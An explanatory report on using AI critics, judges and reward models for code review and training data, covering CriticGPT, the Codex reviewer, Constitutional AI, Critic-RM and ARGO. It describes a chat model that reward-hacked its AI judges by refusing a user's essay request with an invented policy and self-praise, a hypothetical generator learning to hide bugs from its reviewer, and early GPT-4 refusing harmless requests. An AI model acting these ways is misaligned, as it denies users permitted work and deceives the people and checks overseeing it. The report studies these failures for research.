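OpenAI's model had been leaving out bugs that it could find because it was too cautious. Claude Opus 5 gained almost nothing from nearly four more comments per review, so the best length depends on the model. Good ranking also makes the trade-off less severe, because a developer can read the first few comments and stop. Yang and colleagues did not measure how many of the additional comments were false, so these results show only the benefit of longer reviews.

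### When people rely on the reviewer

A cautious reviewer is often silent, and people can mistake its silence for approval. Suppose 20 of 100 changes contain a serious bug. A cautious reviewer comments on 10 of these and on 4 of the 80 sound changes. Of the 86 changes it doesn't comment on, 10 have a serious bug, or 12%. A more aggressive reviewer comments on 16 of the faulty changes and 24 of the sound ones. Of the 60 it doesn't comment on, 4 have a serious bug, or 7%. Silence from either reviewer is far from a guarantee that a change is sound, and it is weaker evidence when the reviewer favors high precision.

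Trębacz and colleagues called over-reliance a serious risk, and Trębacz said in her talk that some people already assumed code was safe to release once the reviewer had approved it. OpenAI recommends Codex as an addition to human review, not a replacement for it. OpenAI also reported that fewer changes needed a later bug fix. That would be good evidence that the reviewer prevents bugs, but OpenAI gave no figures and no comparison with similar code that Codex had not reviewed.

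People seem to be commenting less on each other's code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined open-source projects for AI research and development. Compared with changes in early 2024, changes written with AI received 36% as many human comments per line by June 2026, and changes written without AI received 46% as many. The formal review rate for changes written without AI stayed at about 80%, so people were still approving changes but discussing them less. The data cannot show how much of this decline is due to trust in AI reviewers, since people also had more code to review.

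Projects may also lose something when no person reviews a change. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that projects accepted 45% of changes that only AI tools had reviewed, compared with 68% of those that only people had reviewed. They attributed the gap to noisy comments, which they identified partly by searching for keywords. The gap is weak evidence for that explanation, because people may choose to review the more promising changes.

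Yang and colleagues calculated that people and Claude Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs in their open-source collection, compared with 71.9% for the model alone. The calculation adds the bugs the model found to those people had caught without it, so it assumes that people would search just as carefully after reading the model's review. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who started from an AI review mostly focused on the places it flagged, so a real team would probably catch less than 82.1%.

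## How did critics enter the production of training data?

More than a year before announcing CriticGPT, OpenAI was using GPT-4 to find flaws in GPT-4's answers and turning the results into training data. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the procedure, which had no step for labelers. OpenAI intended CriticGPT to help labelers, but by June 2024 it had only begun to bring such critics into their work. McAleese and colleagues also used CriticGPT to find bad ratings in existing data. They did not test whether labelers with critics produce data that trains a better model.

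| Use of the critic | What OpenAI has documented | What it planned or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a labeler judge an answer | Experiments with CriticGPT, and the start of work to add critics to labeling | Wider use in labeling |
| Finding bad labels in existing data | An audit of ChatGPT answers that labelers had rated "flawless" | Whether correcting the ratings improves a model |
| Supplying a training signal without a person | Comparison data and rewards from GPT-4, and automatic checks for coding models | Training against edited rubrics |

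### Helping labelers judge answers

In its June 2024 announcement, OpenAI said it was "beginning the work to integrate" models like CriticGPT into RLHF labeling and planned to scale the work up and put it into practice. It gave no timetable and did not say how many labelers would get a critic or for which tasks.

Maja Trębacz, who had worked on CriticGPT, later helped build the code reviewer in Codex. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice." They were explaining why programmers needed a reviewer that could reason, use tools and read a whole repository. The remark suggests that CriticGPT itself never became a routine tool, but it doesn't rule out that OpenAI used some critic in labeling, because a labeler who judges one short program needs less from a critic than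 those programmers do.

### Auditing answers rated "flawless"

A labeler's mistake stays in the training data unless someone looks at the answer again. Rechecking every answer would be expensive, so a critic could help by choosing which ones to recheck.

McAleese and colleagues used CriticGPT to check a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a labeler had rated "flawless." CriticGPT, without its search for longer critiques, wrote one critique of each answer. If it reported a problem, a labeler reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the labeler judged the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second labeler gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Most of the tasks did not involve code, so CriticGPT's training on code carried over to other kinds of answers.

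Labelers downgraded 24% of the "flawless" answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, not 24% of all the "flawless" data. The researchers did not publish how many answers CriticGPT flagged. If it flagged 2,000 of 10,000 answers, labelers would have downgraded 480, or 4.8% of the whole set. If it flagged 5,000, they would have downgraded 1,200, or 12%. Neither figure includes flaws that CriticGPT missed, because labelers reviewed only the flagged answers in the audit. Some of the downgrades may also be mistakes, since a labeler can believe a false critique.

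The difference between 24% and 6% combines two effects. CriticGPT selected suspicious answers, and its critiques then showed reviewers where to look. Another group reviewing the same answers without critiques would have separated these effects. If that group had downgraded 15%, for example, selection would explain the rise from 6% to 15%, and the critiques would explain the rise from 15% to 24%.

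The audit still looks like a good use of labelers' time. At a rate of 24%, they find one seriously overrated answer in about every four reviews, compared with one in about 17 at a rate of 6%. When the researchers started with the answers whose critiques the reward model scored highly, they raised the chance of catching a problem and lowered the rate of hallucinated ones. They did not report whether OpenAI corrected the ratings or trained a model on the corrected data.

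A disagreement between a model and a label can reveal a fault in the label or in the instructions for labeling. Trębacz and colleagues mention that the Codex reviewer exposed inconsistencies in datasets that OpenAI had previously trusted for evaluation. GPT-4's errors in sorting texts by a written content policy also helped OpenAI find gaps in the policy, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*.

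### How GPT-4 criticized its own hallucinations

OpenAI's clearest example of critiques that enter training data without a labeler concerns closed-domain hallucinations. These occur when a model has a text to work from and adds information that the text doesn't contain. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes the following procedure:

1. GPT-4 answers a prompt.
2. GPT-4 receives the prompt and the answer, and lists all the hallucinations. If it finds none, the process moves on.
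3. GPT-4 rewrites the answer without the hallucinations it listed.
4. GPT-4 looks for hallucinations in the new answer. If it finds none, OpenAI keeps the original and the new answer as a pair. Otherwise the process repeats, up to five times.

OpenAI added pairs of original and rewritten answers to the reward model's training data, with the rewritten answer marked as better. Saunders and colleagues had also used a model's critiques to rewrite its answers, but they studied whether the rewritten answers were better. In reward model training, the original answer matters too, because the model learns from the difference between the two.

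Suppose an article gives the year a bridge opened, and GPT-4's summary adds an invented price and an invented architect. If GPT-4 lists only the price as a hallucination, the rewrite still names the architect. If the second check also misses the architect, the pair trains the reward model to penalize the invented price but not the invented name. GPT-4 can also wrongly list the year as a hallucination. The rewrite then leaves it out, and the reward model learns to prefer a summary with less correct information. Because the same model does all the checking, it may repeat such mistakes across many pairs.

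OpenAI relied more on people for open-domain hallucinations, which are false claims about the world in general. It collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as not factual and additional labeled comparisons. This division makes sense because GPT-4 can check a summary against the article, but may have no reliable source for checking a claim it makes from memory.

OpenAI reported that its measures against hallucinations raised accuracy on tests such as TruthfulQA from 30% for an earlier version to around 60%. It did not report how much the pairs generated by GPT-4 contributed. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so it mainly tests for open-domain errors, and its scores are weak evidence that a method aimed at closed-domain errors works.

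### Rewarding the right refusals

OpenAI also used GPT-4 to supply part of the reward directly. After RLHF, early versions of GPT-4 still sometimes behaved badly on prompts for which labelers' instructions had been too vague, and they refused some harmless requests. OpenAI addressed these problems with the rule-based reward model, a version of GPT-4 that sorts answers into categories using a human-written rubric. One rubric might distinguish a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, an answer with disallowed content, and a safe answer.

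On prompts known to be harmful, GPT-4 could earn extra reward for refusing, and on prompts known to be safe, for answering. OpenAI combined this reward with the ordinary reward model's score and chose the weights so that the rubric could overcome unwanted preferences:

total reward = reward model's score + weight × rubric reward

Suppose the ordinary reward model gives a polite refusal of a safe question 1.0 and a good answer 0.7. If the rubric reward is 1 for answering and 0 for refusing, the answer gets the higher total whenever the rubric's weight is above 0.3. With a weight of 0.5, the answer gets 1.2 and the refusal gets 1.0.

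OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, a figure that reflects all of GPT-4's safety measures together. The rubric classifier differs from a critic such as CriticGPT because training uses the category the classifier picks, and no labeler reads an explanation of what is wrong.

### Anthropic's Constitutional AI

A few months earlier, Anthropic had gone further in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), training a chat model without any human labels identifying harmful answers. People supplied about ten written principles and a few examples, and a model did the rest in two stages.

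In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers requests that people wrote to provoke harmful behavior. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app for it. The researchers then ask the model to identify what is harmful about its answer. It writes that this would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal, and it rewrites the answer as a refusal that gives these reasons. The model can repeat this critique and revision several times, with principles drawn at random. The researchers then fine-tune a pretrained model on the requests and the final answers, without the critiques.

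The second stage resembles RLHF. The model is given two answers to a harmful request and chooses the better one according to a principle. These choices replace human labels for harmlessness, but people still label helpfulness. A reward model learns from both sets of labels, and the chat model is trained to score well on it.

Anthropic used a model's critiques to produce answers for a model to imitate, while OpenAI used GPT-4's lists of hallucinations to produce pairs for training a reward model. OpenAI continued to rely mainly on human preference labels for rewards and added GPT-4's judgments on selected prompts.

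Bai and colleagues, unlike the CriticGPT researchers, tested the models that their process produced. Labelers found the model trained with AI feedback less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels of harm. But the older models had learned a different standard from the one used in the evaluation. When Anthropic collected the earlier human data, labelers had rewarded evasive answers. In the new evaluation, the researchers told labelers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The result shows that AI feedback can train a model that people prefer, but not that the AI judged harm more accurately than people did.

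### Reward models that write a critique first

*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Critic-RM, a reward model trained at Meta that first writes a critique of an answer and then scores the answer with that critique as input.

Critic-RM's training data started with pairs of answers, each labeled to show which answer was better. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B wrote ten critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10. The researchers kept a pair only if the preferred answer had the higher average score. Llama then improved the critiques by summarizing them or picking the best. During training, Critic-RM first learned to write critiques and then shifted toward predicting which answer the label favored.

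The researchers tested it on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. The table shows the version that picked the best critiques, next to a standard reward model trained on the same preference data:

| Type of question | Standard reward model | Critic-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 98.3% | 97.5% |
| Difficult chat | 74.5% | 79.6% |
| Reasoning | 88.0% | 90.6% |
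| Safety | 83.8% | 94.1% |
| Overall | 86.4% | 90.5% |

Averaging the scores from 32 critiques raised the overall figure to 91.0%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the first critique, and the benefit was largest where the standard model had been weak.

The researchers' method of filtering pairs has a drawback for oversight. If a labeler prefers a program with a hidden bug and the critiques correctly point out the bug, the other program gets a higher score from the critiques, and the researchers discard the pair. This keeps bad critiques out of the training data, but it also removes the cases in which a critic could have corrected a labeler. Critic-RM becomes better at predicting the remaining labels, which is a different goal from finding flaws that labelers miss.

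Yu and colleagues also used Critic-RM to choose the best of 16 answers, and its choices scored higher on a chat benchmark than the standard reward model's. They did not train a chat model against it, which would be a much harder test of its scores.

### What models learn from an AI judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models against AI judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* and found that a more accurate judge does not necessarily produce a better model.

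Open-ended answers have no answer key, so the researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the reference judge. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, which ran from 0 to 9. Some gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. Each smaller judge then supplied the rewards for training small chat models, and the reference judge assessed the results. The agreement statistic in the table would be 100 if a judge always matched the reference judge.

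| Judge used in training | Agreement | Chat models' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell by the end of training |
| The same, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Fell by the end of training |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning, trained only by reinforcement learning | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning, first trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |

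In all four cases, the chat models eventually got nearly perfect scores from the judge that trained them. When the reference judge's scores fell at the same time, the models were reward hacking, which means exploiting faults in their judge. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it. The only successful judge had among the lowest agreement in the table, and the judge with the highest agreement still led to reward hacking.

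Even that success was misleading, because the best-scoring chat model had learned to fool the reference judge as well. When a user asked for at least 350 words on habits a person should change to become successful, the model refused, citing a platform policy against writing essays. It then added an end-of-answer marker, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that forbade exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers inspected over 100 answers and found that the model used this strategy consistently.

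The trick also worked on a judge not used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 rated the model's answers above those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This placed the 8-billion-parameter model ahead of Gemini 2.5. The researchers rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to counter the trick, but it still worked.

A person would notice at once that there is no essay. The AI judges presumably failed to detect this because researchers measure a judge's agreement on ordinary answers, while training pushes a model toward answers unlike any the judge has seen. The reference judge's scores rose slowly for roughly the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly, so a shorter experiment might not have revealed the trick.

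The judges that Liu and colleagues studied were small, graded general requests, and did not have to name a flaw that anyone could check. By contrast, when Shao and colleagues trained DeepSeek's proof critic, they had another model check whether the flaws the critic reported existed. Liu and colleagues' results therefore do not directly test critics like CriticGPT, but they do show that a judge's high score on a fixed test is a poor guide to what happens when a model trains against it.

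### Reading a reward model's preferences

Whether labels come from people, critics or both, a reward model can learn preferences that nobody intended. OpenAI's *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced ARGO, a method for describing those preferences in words. ARGO searches for a written rubric that makes an AI judge choose the same answers as a given reward model. One model proposes rubrics, a judge applies each to pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning makes rubrics that agree closely with the reward model more likely. ARGO also rewrites the instructions for the next round based on earlier attempts.

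If the reward model prefers the first answer with probability p, and the judge does so with probability q, the mismatch for that pair is:

mismatch = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If p is 0.8, the mismatch is 0 when q is also 0.8, about 0.09 when q is 0.6, and about 0.83 when q is 0.2. The mismatch is much larger when a judge confidently makes the opposite choice than when it makes the same choice less confidently.

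Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models for chat. One had learned from a general population similar to ChatGPT's users, and the other from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The general population's rubric ranked concrete results above accuracy, "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. It also favored a confident tone and answers that accepted the user's premise. The experts' rubric put more weight on accuracy, following instructions and avoiding made-up details. The two groups had seen different prompts and answers, so their preferences explain only part of the difference between the rubrics.

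A third reward model scored web pages on their appearance. It gave a higher score to a page with a better layout even though some of the buttons were broken. A critic that tested the buttons could catch this problem, and the researchers likewise suggested adding a separate signal for whether a page works.

The rubrics are incomplete descriptions. For the general population, rubrics trained on the reward model's choices predicted those choices with about 76% accuracy. OpenAI has presented ARGO as a tool for auditing reward models. The researchers left open whether editing a rubric and then training a model against the edited version could remove an unwanted preference.

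### Why OpenAI separates training checks from code review

When OpenAI trains models to write code, it uses automatic checks designed to catch as many mistakes as possible. Trębacz and colleagues explained why these checks should differ from the Codex reviewer that programmers use, but did not say whether the checks write critiques or only give scores.

A check used in training can tolerate more false alarms than a reviewer whose comments people read. It can also use extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to guess what the user wanted. A reviewer for people has to work with incomplete instructions and changing conventions, and people stop trusting it if it insists on the wrong interpretation.

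Using one system for both jobs could also harm the code. If an over-sensitive check penalizes every function that doesn't validate its input, a model trained against it may add validation everywhere, even where another part of the program has already checked the same values. The code then passes but is longer and harder to read. Trębacz and colleagues warned of such "overly cautious or stylised outputs."

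Keeping the reviewer out of the reward also matters because Codex uses the same underlying model to generate and review code. If the reviewer's verdict determined the reward, programs with bugs it missed would receive the same reward as correct ones. The generator could then learn to write bugs that escape review, without any intent to deceive. Separation removes this direct pressure, but the generator and reviewer may still share blind spots.

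Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure this problem. They take some reassurance from similar response rates to comments on code written by Codex and by people, but those rates could stay the same even if the problem occurred. Suppose the reviewer comments on 40 of 100 changes, and authors act on 20 of the comments. The generator then learns to hide half the problems, so the reviewer comments on only 20 changes, and authors act on 10. The response rate is 50% in both cases, and the drop in comments could look like an improvement in the code. Planting bugs, as OpenAI did when testing its critics, could help show whether the code had improved or the reviewer was missing problems.

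### Do better critiques lead to better models?

The case for using critics in labeling rests on the assumption that if labelers catch more bugs, their data will train a better model. McAleese and colleagues stated this assumption openly. Because of the cost, they did not test it by training models on labels made with and without critics.

Finding more bugs may not improve RLHF training data, because RLHF learns from comparisons. If two programs have the same bug, reporting it in both doesn't change which one is better. If the labeler already preferred the better program, finding another bug in the worse one doesn't change the ranking either. A critic improves a comparison only when it reveals a difference that leads the labeler to reverse a wrong choice. In OpenAI's test with competition problems, critiques did not significantly help labelers pick the working program.

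Training on more accurate labels could produce a model that is worse in some respects, if critics add the consistent biases that McAleese and colleagues warned of. Suppose labelers working alone choose the worse program 20% of the time, and their mistakes are random. A reward model can still learn which kinds of programs are better if it has enough comparisons, because labelers choose the better one 80% of the time.

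Now suppose a critic reduces the errors to 5%, but all the remaining errors involve recursive functions, which call themselves. The critic wrongly describes these functions as unsafe, and labelers always believe it. The labels are 95% accurate instead of 80%, yet the reward model learns to score the worse program higher whenever the better one is recursive. Training will then discourage recursion even where it is the best solution.

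The experiments at other companies do not settle the question, because none of the three compared models trained on labels people made with a critic's help to models trained on labels people made without it. Bai and colleagues replaced labelers' judgments of harm instead of improving them, Yu and colleagues did not train a chat model, and Liu and colleagues used a model's judgments in place of human labels.

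McAleese and colleagues also noted that few long-term studies track labelers' productivity and final model quality when companies use such methods in production. A company could collect this evidence during ordinary work by giving critics to only some of its labelers, but it would still have to train a separate model on each group's labels.
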